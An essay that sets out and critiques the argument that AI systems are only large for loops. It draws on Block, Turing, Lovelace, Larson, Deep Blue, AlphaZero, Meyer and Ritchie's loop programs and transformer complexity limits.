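# Whether automated computation at scale can be intelligent: the objection that AI is only a larger for loop

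## What the objection says and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do tasks people do by thinking, such as translating, playing chess or writing programs. Most of what the public now calls AI is built on language models. A language model is a neural network, which is roughly a very large formula with adjustable numbers. Its makers train it to predict the next piece of text, and usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. They have improved these models largely by increasing their scale, meaning the size of the model, the amount of data, and the computation used to train or run it. Many forecasts of human-level AI, which could do the full range of human cognitive work, assume that more scale will bring more ability.

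A common objection holds that none of this could amount to intelligence. A computer repeats simple steps. It does so automatically, and nobody needs intelligence to repeat a simple step. A data centre full of chips repeats more of them, and faster, but the result is only a larger for loop, a for loop being the program instruction that repeats a block of steps a set number of times. The phrase has no known author. It is a remark one meets in online threads and in conversation, and since people rarely spell it out, it helps to put it as an argument:

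P1. An AI system is an algorithm: simple steps, repeated automatically.

P2. Carrying out such steps takes no intelligence.

P3. More repetition adds quantity and makes no difference in kind.

Therefore, no AI system is intelligent, at any scale.

P4. Matching human cognition requires intelligence.

Therefore, scaling will not produce human-level AI, and forecasts that rely on scaling fail.

The argument looks valid, but P2 is ambiguous. It may mean that each single step takes no intelligence, which is hard to deny when the step is multiplying two numbers. Or it may mean that the whole run of steps takes none, however long and however organised. The second reading would establish the conclusion by itself, so nobody who doubts the conclusion will grant it. The fair reading is therefore the first, and P3 then has to mean that no number of unintelligent steps, in any arrangement, makes up something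 intelligent. That is a claim about every possible arrangement, so it isn't a truism, even if "more of the same is only more of the same" sounds like one. The firing of a single neuron presumably takes no intelligence either, so anyone who holds this version of P3 should explain why neurons can add up to a thinking person and program steps cannot.

### Relatives of the objection in print

Published versions of the objection tend to contain the word "just". *Against LLM reductionism* collects claims that language models are "just" pattern matchers, look-up tables or autocomplete. Erik Larson claims in Mind Matters (2025) that bigger models are still automation, which is close to P3.

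The usual defence of P2 is that if following a simple algorithm were enough for intelligence, ordinary software such as payroll programs would have been intelligent for decades. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that running any algorithm is intelligent, but hardly anyone thinks that. Even *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), which answers yes, denies general intelligence to a pocket calculator, in a passage that appears in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

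A better defence uses cases where mechanical behaviour fools people. *There's no I in AI* (2025) gives the example of the Sphex wasp, whose actions look intelligent but are entirely mechanical. The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It picks out key words by rank. Since "father" outranks "everybody", typing "My father is afraid of everybody" brings up a stock question about fathers. If it finds no key word, it falls back on something the user typed earlier, or on a last-ditch line such as asking who the psychiatrist is here. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The case shows that people attribute intelligence too readily, but not that every mechanical process lacks it, which P2 and P3 together require.

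In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) applies the same suspicion to current models. She proposes that a system that others see as reasoning only models which word forms occur where in text, and that people use it to output likely next words repeatedly. In her account, readers then imagine a mind behind the words, because that is how people make sense of any language. Bender would probably not accept P1 as worded, since she denies that "AI" names any one kind of technology.

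Alfredo Vannacci gives the most careful version of the objection in *AI and the human mind* (2026), a letter to *Nature* replying to Chen and colleagues. Vannacci argues that intelligence is the only available explanation when a person behaves intelligently, whereas a language model's behaviour can be fully explained by its known mechanism of predicting tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words). On this view, the model's behaviour gives no ground for inferring understanding. Vannacci accepts that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, and so does not claim that computation can never be intelligent, whatever its scale.

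By the same reasoning, if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely from the workings of neurons, they would have to stop calling people intelligent. Vannacci has an answer of sorts, which is that the concept of intelligence originated with human minds, so it still applies to them whatever anyone discovers about them. But then the argument depends on where the concept came from, and no longer on the fact that engineers know how a language model works.

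### Algorithms and loops

An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite set of exact steps that a person or machine can carry out without judgement. Most useful algorithms repeat some of their steps, and programming languages have two basic instructions for this.

A for loop repeats a block of steps a number of times fixed before the repetition starts. This one adds up the numbers from 1 to 100:

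```
total = 0
for n from 1 to 100:
    total = total + n
```

A while loop repeats a block of steps until some condition is true, which may be never. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, a and b, is a while loop that stops when b reaches zero:

```
while b is not 0:
    r = remainder of a / b
    a = b
    b = r
```

Starting from 48 and 18, the loop runs three times and leaves the answer, 6, in the variable a. The number of rounds varies with the pair, and no line of the program sets it in advance. Euclid's loop always stops, but a loop that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches a whole number whose square is 2 runs forever.

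### Where the loops are in a current system

As far as loops go, P1 is literally true of language models. Andrej Karpathy (2026), in *microgpt.py*, wrote out a complete one, training included, in about 200 lines of plain Python. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made it tiny: it learns from a list of people's names and then generates new ones letter by letter. It has 4,192 adjustable numbers, or parameters, where large commercial models have many billions. Leaving out the details, training goes like this:

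```
for each of 1,000 training steps:
    take one name from the list
    for each letter in the name:
        for each layer of the network:
            transform the numbers that stand for the letter
        give every possible next letter a probability
    compute the error over the whole name
    for each of the 4,192 parameters:
        shift it slightly, so as to lower the error
```

If the network gives the correct next letter a probability of p, the error for that letter is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. A network that spread its probability evenly over the 27 available symbols (26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name) would have an error of about 3.3 per letter. The program uses the chain rule of calculus to work out which way to shift each parameter to reduce the error. The network computes in stages called layers,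 and the program loops over them. Karpathy's model has one layer, so this loop runs only once, whereas OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96 layers. Another loop inside the layer runs over four "attention heads", which compute how much weight each earlier letter gets in processing the current one.

The program generates a name with another loop. It feeds the network the start marker, draws a letter at random according to the probabilities the network outputs, and feeds that letter back in to draw the next one. It does this at most 16 times and stops early if it draws the end marker. Strictly, this is a for loop with an early exit, which falls between the two definitions above. Commercial chatbots produce their answers in the same way, one token at a time.

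Karpathy writes in *microgpt*, the post that accompanies the code, that the file holds the full algorithmic content and that "Everything else is just efficiency." The file is one of the best examples a supporter of the for-loop objection could cite. However, it leaves out the further training that commercial models go through. Some of its loops also don't have to run in sequence. Large systems compute all the attention heads at the same time on parallel hardware, but they have to compute the layers, and the tokens of an answer, one after another because each needs the result of the last.

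Around the model, programmers now put more loops. An agent is a language model run repeatedly, with tools, so that the result of each action feeds the next step. Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how this works in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. In outline:

```
text = instructions + the user's request
output = model(text)
while output is a tool call:
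    result = run the tool
    text = text + output + result
    output = model(text)
show output to the user
```

A tool call is output that the surrounding program treats as a command, for instance to list the files in a folder. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The text grows with every round, and a model can take in only a limited amount at once, so Codex replaces the text with a shorter substitute when it gets too long. This process is a while loop that stops when the model outputs a message to the user with no tool call in it.

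In 2026 many programmers wrapped a second loop around that one. *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) opens with a remark by Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code: "My job is to write loops." Ronacher describes an agent that takes a task from a queue, attempts it and stops. An outer program, often using a language model as the judge, then decides whether the task is finished. If it isn't, the program continues the session, starts a new one or passes the task to another machine. Ronacher finds that this works astonishingly well for translating existing code into another programming language and for running performance experiments. He finds it poor for code that has to last, because each round tends to add another small safeguard until nobody understands the program. The number of rounds therefore affects the result, for better or worse depending on the work, but a defender of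 P3 can say that this is still a difference of quantity.

Karpathy has also put model training inside a loop, in which an agent repeatedly adjusted the 630 lines of training code for a small model (Fortune, 2026). He expects every leading laboratory to do the same with swarms of agents that try ideas on small models and promote the best ideas to larger ones, with people contributing "optionally".

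The word "simple" in P1 is more doubtful than "repeated". Karpathy's loops fit on a page, but what a trained model does depends on its parameters, which no programmer wrote. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, complains that people who make the "just" remarks confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does afterwards. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, and on one theory the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input, but a person doing a sum is thinking about carrying the one, not about reproduction or prediction.

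Alexander's example from AI is an Anthropic study of how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the network represents features such as the position in the line as helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Each operation is still arithmetic, which is consistent with P1, but "a few simple steps, repeated" describes the code much better than it describes the trained network.

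### Three things "intelligent" might mean

In the 1981 paper that discusses Weizenbaum's program, Block uses "intelligence" to mean "something like the possession of thought or reason", not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. The objection holds that AI systems have no intelligence in Block's sense, so a better test score is irrelevant to the objection.

Test scores measure intelligence as a matter of degree. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, Chen and colleagues grade the evidence in tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. In February 2026 they held that the leading models had reached the first two. A defender of P1 to P3 can accept all of this and still deny that the performance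 involves any thought. Chen and colleagues take the performance as evidence of thought, as people do with one another.

Consciousness is felt experience, such as the hurting of a pain, and Block's discussion gives a reason to distinguish it from intelligence. A perfect actor could show every sign of pain and feel nothing. It is much less clear how something with no intelligence could perfectly pretend to be intelligent, since pretending that well seems to take intelligence, though Block thinks it is possible. So a person may be sure that no program feels anything and still be undecided about whether a program can be intelligent.

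Three philosophical positions differ over what makes a system intelligent, or gives it mental states at all.

Behaviourism about intelligence is the view that anything with the capacity to behave intelligently is intelligent. In the version Block examines, a system has conversational intelligence if it can respond sensibly to anything anyone might say to it, regardless of how it produces its responses.

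Block uses the term "psychologism" for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every possible situation while one was fully intelligent and the other not at all. Block defends this possibility by imagining a machine that works from stored replies.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever material it occurs in. A functionalist would say that a program running on silicon had beliefs if its internal states caused one another, and caused behaviour, as beliefs do.

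The objection requires behaviourism to be false, because a behaviourist would consider the facts about loops in P1 irrelevant. Psychologism allows the objection but does not establish it. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but turn out to have quite different psychological mechanisms from ours. He writes that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". A defender of the objection therefore has to explain why repeated simple steps in particular rule out thought.

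P4 also has its own problem. Chen and colleagues, as quoted in a comment on Daily Nous, start from general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. If matching human cognition means only this, P4 causes trouble for the objection whether psychologism or behaviourism is true. If psychologism is true, a system without thought could in principle match human cognition, so P4 is false. If behaviourism is true, P4 holds, but a system that performs well enough is intelligent, so the conclusion about "any scale" is false. A defender can still make the practical claim that no unthinking system anyone could build will in fact perform as people do. *My argument against AGI*, an entry for a 2022 forecasting prize, had to persuade its judges of this kind of prediction about performance. The fact that computers run loops does not establish it.

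## Automation and thought

P2, the premise that carrying out simple steps takes no intelligence, is appealing largely because of machines people already own. Automating a task means having a mechanism do it without the thought a person would have used. Many kitchen appliances work this way, and people don't believe that they think.

Katja Grace's *Automated intelligence is not AI* (2020) compares how people and devices do four tasks. Someone making toast over a fire has to watch the bread, judge how brown it is and adjust, while a toaster holds the bread at the right distance from a steady heat source for the right length of time. A person cleaning an oven identifies the different kinds of dirt and plans how to remove them, whereas a self-cleaning oven just gets very hot. Carving a rabbit out of chocolate takes knowledge of what rabbits look like and how to move a knife, but with a mould,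 all the knowledge about rabbits is in the shape of the tin. Pouring orange juice by hand means recognising the glass, judging where it is and watching it while moving. An automatic dispenser needs only a button that a glass can press from a narrow range of positions, and a tap that pours into a spot the glass covers in all of those positions.

A person toasting bread over a fire runs a while loop, toasting until the bread is brown. A toaster runs something closer to a for loop, with the number of seconds fixed beforehand, so it doesn't need to detect whether the bread is brown.

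Grace explains these cases by which resources are plentiful. People have intelligence to spare, so they use it to save scarcer things. One could make toast without watching it by leaving many slices at different distances from the fire and eating the one that came out well, but that takes a lot of bread. Intelligence is also flexible enough to help with almost any problem, while a tool that exactly suits the problem at hand is rarely available. If the same problem keeps coming up, it becomes worth getting the ideal tool, which frees intelligence for other things. Until computers can act much as brains do, Grace expects the substitute for thought to be whatever is cheap at the time, "such as metal".

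So a machine can do a task without thinking even if a person would need to think to do it. But these cases support P2 less than they seem to, because each machine can work without thought only when someone has arranged for the problem to be the same every time. A basic toaster doesn't check the bread, so a frozen slice comes out pale. Grace's explanation contrasts fixed tools with flexible intelligence, but doesn't settle how to treat a flexible mechanism. A language model doesn't fit neatly into either category. Training one has a huge up-front cost, like making a mould, but people then use it on whatever comes up, as they use their own intelligence.

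### Larson's case that AI is automation

Erik Larson, author of *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, considers language models a real advance but still automation, like a toaster. He first argued in a 2016 essay that what people call AI is just automation, and Mind Matters' *Surprise* (2025) reprints part of that essay with a new introduction. He now places language models, which can converse on a great many topics, in a third category, "Wide AI", between narrow systems such as chess programs and a general intelligence.

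Mind Matters' *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance* argues that engineers building any AI system first represent the problem in a form a computer can work on, such as a tree of possible games for chess or a string of tokens for a sentence. They then specify a finite sequence of steps that operates on the representation. Automating a problem requires doing both, and doing both narrows the problem. That is why IBM's chess computer Deep Blue couldn't play checkers, and why AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, couldn't hold a conversation. Language models have more breadth, but Larson attributes it to predicting tokens at a larger scale, using the same two-part method. Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence, Science and the Limits of Knowledge* (2025) adds that to make such a system general, engineers would have to remove the constraints that made it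 work.

Larson's claim depends on what counts as narrowing. If representing a problem and specifying finite steps is enough, then every algorithm is narrow whatever it can do, and Larson has only restated P1. If narrowing means fitting a system to one domain, the claim is true of Deep Blue, whose tree of positions can represent only chess. It is hard to defend for language models, because they work with text, which can represent anything people can write down, including chess games, tax law and computer programs.

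Automated systems also differ in how much of the task their builders specify. IBM's engineers divided the quiz show *Jeopardy!* into fixed stages for their system Watson, which parsed the text, interpreted the clue and then retrieved an answer. The engineers who build a language model specify how to train it, but they don't write down the steps for translating Portuguese or finding the bug in a program. The model is still automation in that it does the work without the user having to think it through, but unlike a toaster, it wasn't designed by someone who understood the task beforehand and built the solution into it.

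Larson also claims that "Broader imitation is not deeper generality." This may be right, since a system that had practised a thousand tasks could still fail at the next one. Testing the claim would require measuring how quickly a system learns unfamiliar tasks, rather than how many it can already do, and its fixed architecture doesn't answer that question. Larson's evidence is mostly errors, such as invented facts and brittle reasoning. These are real faults, but they are odd evidence for automation, which people usually value for doing the same thing reliably. Larson took GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, as a sign that scaling had reached its limits, but OpenAI and its competitors have since released much stronger models, which weakens that part of the case.

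### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

The idea that a machine's makers do its thinking for it is much older than language models. In the 1840s, Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine was a design for a general-purpose mechanical computer, which he never completed. Ada Lovelace wrote then that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform". The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave several replies, some stronger than others.

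Douglas Hartree pointed out that Lovelace's remark doesn't rule out building a machine that thinks for itself. She only lacked evidence that the machines of her day could do so. Turing adds that the Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. If any such computer can think for itself, the Analytical Engine could too, given a suitable program.

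Another reply, from Turing, is that machines often surprised him, usually because he had hurried his calculations of what they would do and got them wrong. He expected the objection that the surprise was a creative act of his own and no credit to the machine. He answered that being surprised takes as much of a creative act when the cause is a person or a book. But a pair of dice can also surprise people, so surprise shows little about the thing observed, beyond the observer's failure to predict it.

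Turing's better argument explains why people think machines cannot surprise anyone. They mistakenly assume that whoever knows a fact also knows, at once, everything that follows from it. If that were true, a machine that only worked out consequences would add nothing to what its programmer had put in. But although the rules of chess determine which moves are best, knowing the rules is not enough to find those moves. This bears directly on P2, because a long run of simple steps works out consequences.

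Turing's final reply, in the part of the paper on learning machines, fits current systems best. He proposed writing a program that imitates a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. A reward would make the behaviour that led up to it more likely, and a punishment would make it less likely. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He expected that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which is hard to reconcile with the view that a machine does only what people know how to order it to do. Larson counts mistakes as a symptom of automation, but Turing expected them from a machine that learned in this way, because learned processes don't give certain results.

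Turing argues that a machine can learn while always obeying the same fixed rules because learning changes only humbler, more temporary ones. He compares the fixed rules to the Constitution of the United States. Training Karpathy's small language model likewise changes its parameters but not the procedure for adjusting them.

Turing supposed that intelligent behaviour departs slightly from the completely disciplined behaviour of ordinary computation, without becoming random or falling into "pointless repetitive loops". He also compared machines to atomic piles, which bears on P3. When a neutron enters a small pile, the disturbance it causes dies away, as an idea does in a machine that only responds to what someone puts in. If the pile is large enough, the disturbance keeps growing. More of the same material produces a different kind of behaviour, so P3 is not true of everything. Turing asked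 whether a machine could be "supercritical" in this way, but admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument that one could.

### The designers' intelligence and the machine's own

A supporter of Lovelace can accept all this and still say that people built the learning machine and chose its lessons, so any intelligence it shows belongs to them. Block faces a version of this argument because his imaginary machine gives only replies that its programmers stored in it. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", then considers the objection that one could say the same of any intelligent machine.

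Block replies that whether a machine's intelligence is its own depends on what its makers put in. If they equip it with ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a person's intelligence is their own even if it is largely the work of skilful parents. Block contrasts this with a performance that merely echoes someone else's intelligence. He imagines a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's move and plays it against the second, then plays the second's answer against the first, and so on. Jones got the method from a comic book, and every good move in both games is a grandmaster's, so his play is no evidence that he is clever.

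One can therefore ask whether anyone had already thought of the particular response a machine gave. For Jones and the stored-reply machine, the answer is always yes.

### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

Two real chess programs are harder to classify than Jones. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who worked on it, credit the win to, among other things, a chip for searching chess positions, massively parallel hardware, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

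Programs of this type look ahead through possible moves and replies, score the positions they reach, and assume that each side will choose what is best for it. They save time by skipping any line that they can prove to be worse than another. In the chess program Stockfish, whose design is similar, the score is a weighted sum:

```
score = w1*f1 + w2*f2 + w3*f3 + ...
```

Each f is a feature of the position, such as king safety or pawn structure, and each w is the weight given to that feature. Chess experts worked out the features by hand.

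AlphaZero has no such list. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started with the rules of the game and a neural network whose parameters were random, and had the program play against itself. For any position the network gives a probability for each move, p, and a predicted result, v. A search uses these to choose which lines to explore, and ends with a revised set of move probabilities, π. When the game is over, its actual result, z, is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then shifts the parameters to reduce this quantity, plus a penalty on large parameters:

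```
(z - v)^2 - π · log p
```

The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting who will win. The second shrinks as its initial guesses about moves come closer to what the search found. Better guesses improve the next search, and the cycle repeats for 700,000 training steps. Because the number of steps is fixed, the cycle fits the definition of a for loop.

After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its neural network directed the search to the more promising lines. The same method also beat leading programs at Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with the same settings except for the amount of randomness used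 to keep it exploring.

Neither program is an echo in the way that Jones is. Nobody at IBM could have beaten Kasparov, so its engineers had not thought of the winning moves beforehand. The moves came from Deep Blue's database or its search. Deep Blue judged positions largely by its builders' standards, but AlphaZero did not. During training it arrived independently at each of the twelve openings that human players use most. In Go, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had found rules of thumb that worked, and programs had to learn from game records or self-play. People therefore could not have told a program how to play Go at this level. If Lovelace's claim means that machines do only what people already know how to do, it is false.

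Larson's complaint holds up better. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and the copy that plays chess can't play Go, although *Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. So a skill can be a machine's own and still be narrow. Language models are much broader, but their makers train them on text that people wrote, which makes it harder to tell when they are only echoing it.

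The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, thought the right reason to deny Deep Blue much intelligence was its narrowness. It couldn't recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He rejected the more popular reason, that it searched millions of lines "blindly". He argued that any explanation of intelligence will have to refer to smaller pieces of behaviour that are not themselves intelligent, because intelligent pieces would still need explaining. The steps of a truly intelligent computer would therefore look as blind as Deep Blue's. If he is right, we should expect P2, read as a claim about single steps, to be true of any intelligent system, so its truth is no evidence that a system lacks intelligence.

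McDermott also distrusted what people report about their own thinking. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the board position with 10,000 others they have studied. The grandmaster is unaware of these comparisons, and the right move "just occurs to them", so people call it insight. When a computer makes the same comparisons, anyone can inspect the record and see how laborious they are.

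### The AI effect

People often stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it, a habit known as the AI effect. Turing described something like it in 1948. In a passage quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, he wrote that when we can explain and predict a thing's behaviour, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence", so two people could disagree about whether the same object is intelligent. Kasparov did feel that temptation when he played Deep Blue in February 1996. In Time's *THE DAY THAT I SENSED A NEW KIND OF INTELLIGENCE*, he called one of its pawn sacrifices "a wonderful and extremely human move".

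Kasparov won that 1996 match after losing the first game. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report on the match in The Spokesman-Review, quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as saying, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Ernest Davis writes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Hofstadter speculated in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and preferred to talk about poetry. Davis found this far-fetched even then.

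Hofstadter's change of mind was reasonable, though it is easy to accuse him of moving the goalposts. He had claimed that mastery of chess requires general intelligence, and Deep Blue was coming close to mastery while being unable to talk about poetry or anything else. He gave up a mistaken belief about chess. He concluded that a player can bypass deep thinking, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings", not that Kasparov wasn't a deep thinker. Grace's cases are discoveries of the same sort. For example, before toasters existed, someone might well have supposed that browning bread evenly takes judgement.

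McDermott used Hofstadter's comparison for the opposite purpose. He argued that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter uses flapping to stand for thought, while McDermott uses it to stand for the human way of thinking. The comparison can't show which of them is right, because they disagree about whether Deep Blue thought in the first place.

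In the same report, the philosopher John Searle dismissed Deep Blue as no more significant than a pocket calculator, because he held that human intelligence requires consciousness. That view may be mistaken, but Searle hadn't changed his standard in response to Deep Blue, since it was never about playing chess. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon hadn't changed his either. He held that a computer thinks to some degree when it searches selectively for an answer, and he was happy to say that Deep Blue thought in this sense.

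People can fairly be accused of moving the goalposts when they decide that a task doesn't require intelligence only because engineers know how the machine does it or because a machine has done it. Someone who would still call McDermott's grandmaster insightful after learning about the 10,000 positions can't refuse to call a computer insightful merely because its method is known. The second reason appears in Larson's description of current systems as "automation by definition", meaning mechanical simulations of tasks that "once required human intelligence". On that definition, a task stops requiring intelligence as soon as a machine does it. A machine that did everything people do would still be automation, so no evidence could count against Larson's claim.

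It is fairer to deny that a machine is intelligent by naming an ability it lacks, and a critic who does so should drop the objection if a later machine has that ability. McDermott complained, for example, that Deep Blue couldn't discuss its games, which is no objection to a system that does. The discovery that chess takes less thought than people supposed also came from a machine that only played chess. To show that a system that plays chess, discusses the game, translates and writes programs is not intelligent, a critic would have to find a separate shortcut for each task or one that works for all of them, and it is not obvious how ashortcut that general would differ from intelligence.

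## What a loop can and cannot compute

P1 describes an AI system as an algorithm that repeats simple steps. Mathematicians worked out most of what such an algorithm can compute long before language models existed, and their results do little to support the objection. Most of the limits on loops are too remote to matter in practice, and those that do matter seem to apply to people too.

### Programs made only of for loops

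*The complexity of loop programs* (Meyer and Ritchie, 1967) studies a small programming language whose only means of repetition is the for loop. Its programs work on registers, each holding a non-negative whole number of any size. An instruction can copy one register into another, add one to a register or set it to zero. "LOOP X" repeats everything up to the matching "END" as many times as the number in X when the loop starts. Changing X inside the loop doesn't alter the count, so every program in the language stops.

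The language has no instruction for subtraction, but this program takes one away from X by counting up from zero and ending one short:

```
A = 0
LOOP X
    X = A
    A = A + 1
END
```

If X starts at 5, the loop copies 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 into it in turn, so X ends at 4. Putting the whole program inside another loop that runs Y times subtracts Y from X. Longer programs can multiply, take powers or find the thousandth prime number.

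Meyer and Ritchie proved that for-loop programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. Logicians build these from a few trivial functions, such as adding one, by feeding functions into one another and by a scheme called primitive recursion, which defines each value of a function from the value before:

```
f(x, 0)     = g(x)
f(x, y + 1) = h(x, y, f(x, y))
```

If g always gives 0 and h adds x to the previous value, then f is multiplication. The scheme matches a for loop because one can compute f(x, y) by starting from g(x) and applying h exactly y times.

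Nearly every function that anyone has a practical reason to compute is primitive recursive. In the 1920s Wilhelm Ackermann found a function that isn't, although a computer can still compute it. Meyer and Ritchie's results show why for loops can't. Meyer and Ritchie define a series of functions, each of which repeats the one before. The function f0 adds 2 to a number (or only 1, if the number is 0 or 1). f1(x) is the result of starting from 1 and applying f0 x times, f2(x) is the result of starting from 1 and applying f1 x times, and so on. So f1 doubles any number above zero, f2(x) is 2 to the power x, and f3(x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below, so that f3(4) is 65,536.

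Meyer and Ritchie proved that if a for-loop program has k instructions and its loops are nested at most n deep, its running time is at most the result of applying fₙ k times to its largest input. The next function in the series, fₙ₊₁, eventually outgrows every bound of this form. Define Ack(x) as fₓ(x), which is a version of Ackermann's function. Its values for 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 4 and 16, and its value for 4 is a tower of 65,536 twos. A for-loop program has a fixed text, so its nesting depth is fixed, while Ack(x) uses the next function in the series each time x increases by one. For large enough x, the program must stop before it could count up to Ack(x), so no for-loop program can compute Ack.

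A while loop has no such trouble. This one computes Ack(x) by keeping a list of the functions it still has to apply:

```
v = x
list = [x]
while list is not empty:
    take the last number, n, off the list
    if n is 0:
        v = f0(v)
    else:
        add v copies of n - 1 to the list
        v = 1
```

When the list is empty, v holds the answer. The list can grow enormously along the way, and the program doesn't set the number of rounds beforehand. Programs with while loops can compute every function that any known kind of computer can, but some never stop. Meyer and Ritchie point out that this is unavoidable, because a language powerful enough for arbitrarily complex computations can also express infinite ones.

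### Why people don't need the while loop either

The phrase "only a larger for loop" is inaccurate for agents such as Codex, which run in a while loop. Even if it were accurate, it would not count against an AI system, though someone might think the limits of for loops support the phrase because human thought is open-ended and a for loop is not.

In one of their proofs, Meyer and Ritchie rewrite a program made of for loops as a single for loop around a list of its instructions. Each instruction has a flag and takes effect only when that flag is on. It then also turns on the flag of the instruction that should run next. If the loop runs at least as many rounds as the original program takes steps, the result is the same, and any extra rounds do nothing. The same method works on programs with while loops, provided that one knows a limit on the running time.

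A human life has such a limit. A hundred years is about 3.2 billion seconds. If a computer could imitate a brain by updating a model of it a million times per simulated second, a for loop of about 3.2 quadrillion rounds would cover the whole life. Any doubt that a computer could imitate a brain is about the steps inside the loop, so replacing "for" with "while" wouldn't remove it. No person has written out Ack(4) either, and its digits wouldn't fit in the observable universe.

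For loops can specify far more computation than any physical device can carry out. Meyer and Ritchie remark that a program whose running time grows like f7 "might just as well contain an infinite loop", because it would outlast the Milky Way on any input above two.

### Five cups in one pass

These results cover programs whose steps are unrestricted. A language model's steps are more restricted, which might limit what it can compute. Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer, in which each layer processes all the tokens of the text in parallel. Producing one token takes one pass through the layers, so GPT-3 uses the same 96 layers per token whether the text has ten tokens or a thousand.

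Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from a limit they had proved earlier. In a single pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC0. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length, if a gate may take a majority vote among any number of inputs. TC0 includes many useful tasks, such as multiplying two long numbers and sorting a list. The theorem assumes that the number of digits the network uses to store each internal number grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. The limit holds for any parameter values, so training cannot remove it.

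A version of the shell game shows what the limit rules out. Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. The model reads a list of n swaps, each naming two positions, and has to give the final order, which is one of 120 possible orders. Starting from ABCDE, swapping positions 1 and 2 gives BACDE, swapping 2 and 5 then gives BECDA, and swapping 1 and 3 gives CEBDA.

A model that has to answer in one pass cannot write down the orders in between. It could combine all the swaps in pairs at the same time, replacing each pair with the single rearrangement that has the same effect, and then combine the results in pairs again. Each combination only requires looking up one of 14,400 possible pairs of rearrangements. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, while the number of layers in the model is fixed.

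With up to four cups, a cleverer method needs no extra rounds. For two cups, a network can count the swaps, and the cups have changed places if the number is odd. It can count in one pass because the order of the swaps doesn't matter. For three or four cups the order does matter, but more elaborate shortcuts still exist. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) attributes them to solvability, a mathematical property that the set of possible rearrangements loses once there are five or more items.

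In the 1980s David Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of five items is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) uses Barrington's result for a similar puzzle about tracing lines, which needs only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. Each of these can be written as exactly four swaps, so the cup game is no easier than the line puzzle.

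A transformer that could track five cups through any number of swaps in one pass would therefore mean that TC0 and NC1 are the same class. Complexity theorists generally believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it, so the conclusion that no transformer can do this depends on an unproved conjecture. In November 2026, AI systems proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, about circuits that add and multiply. Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

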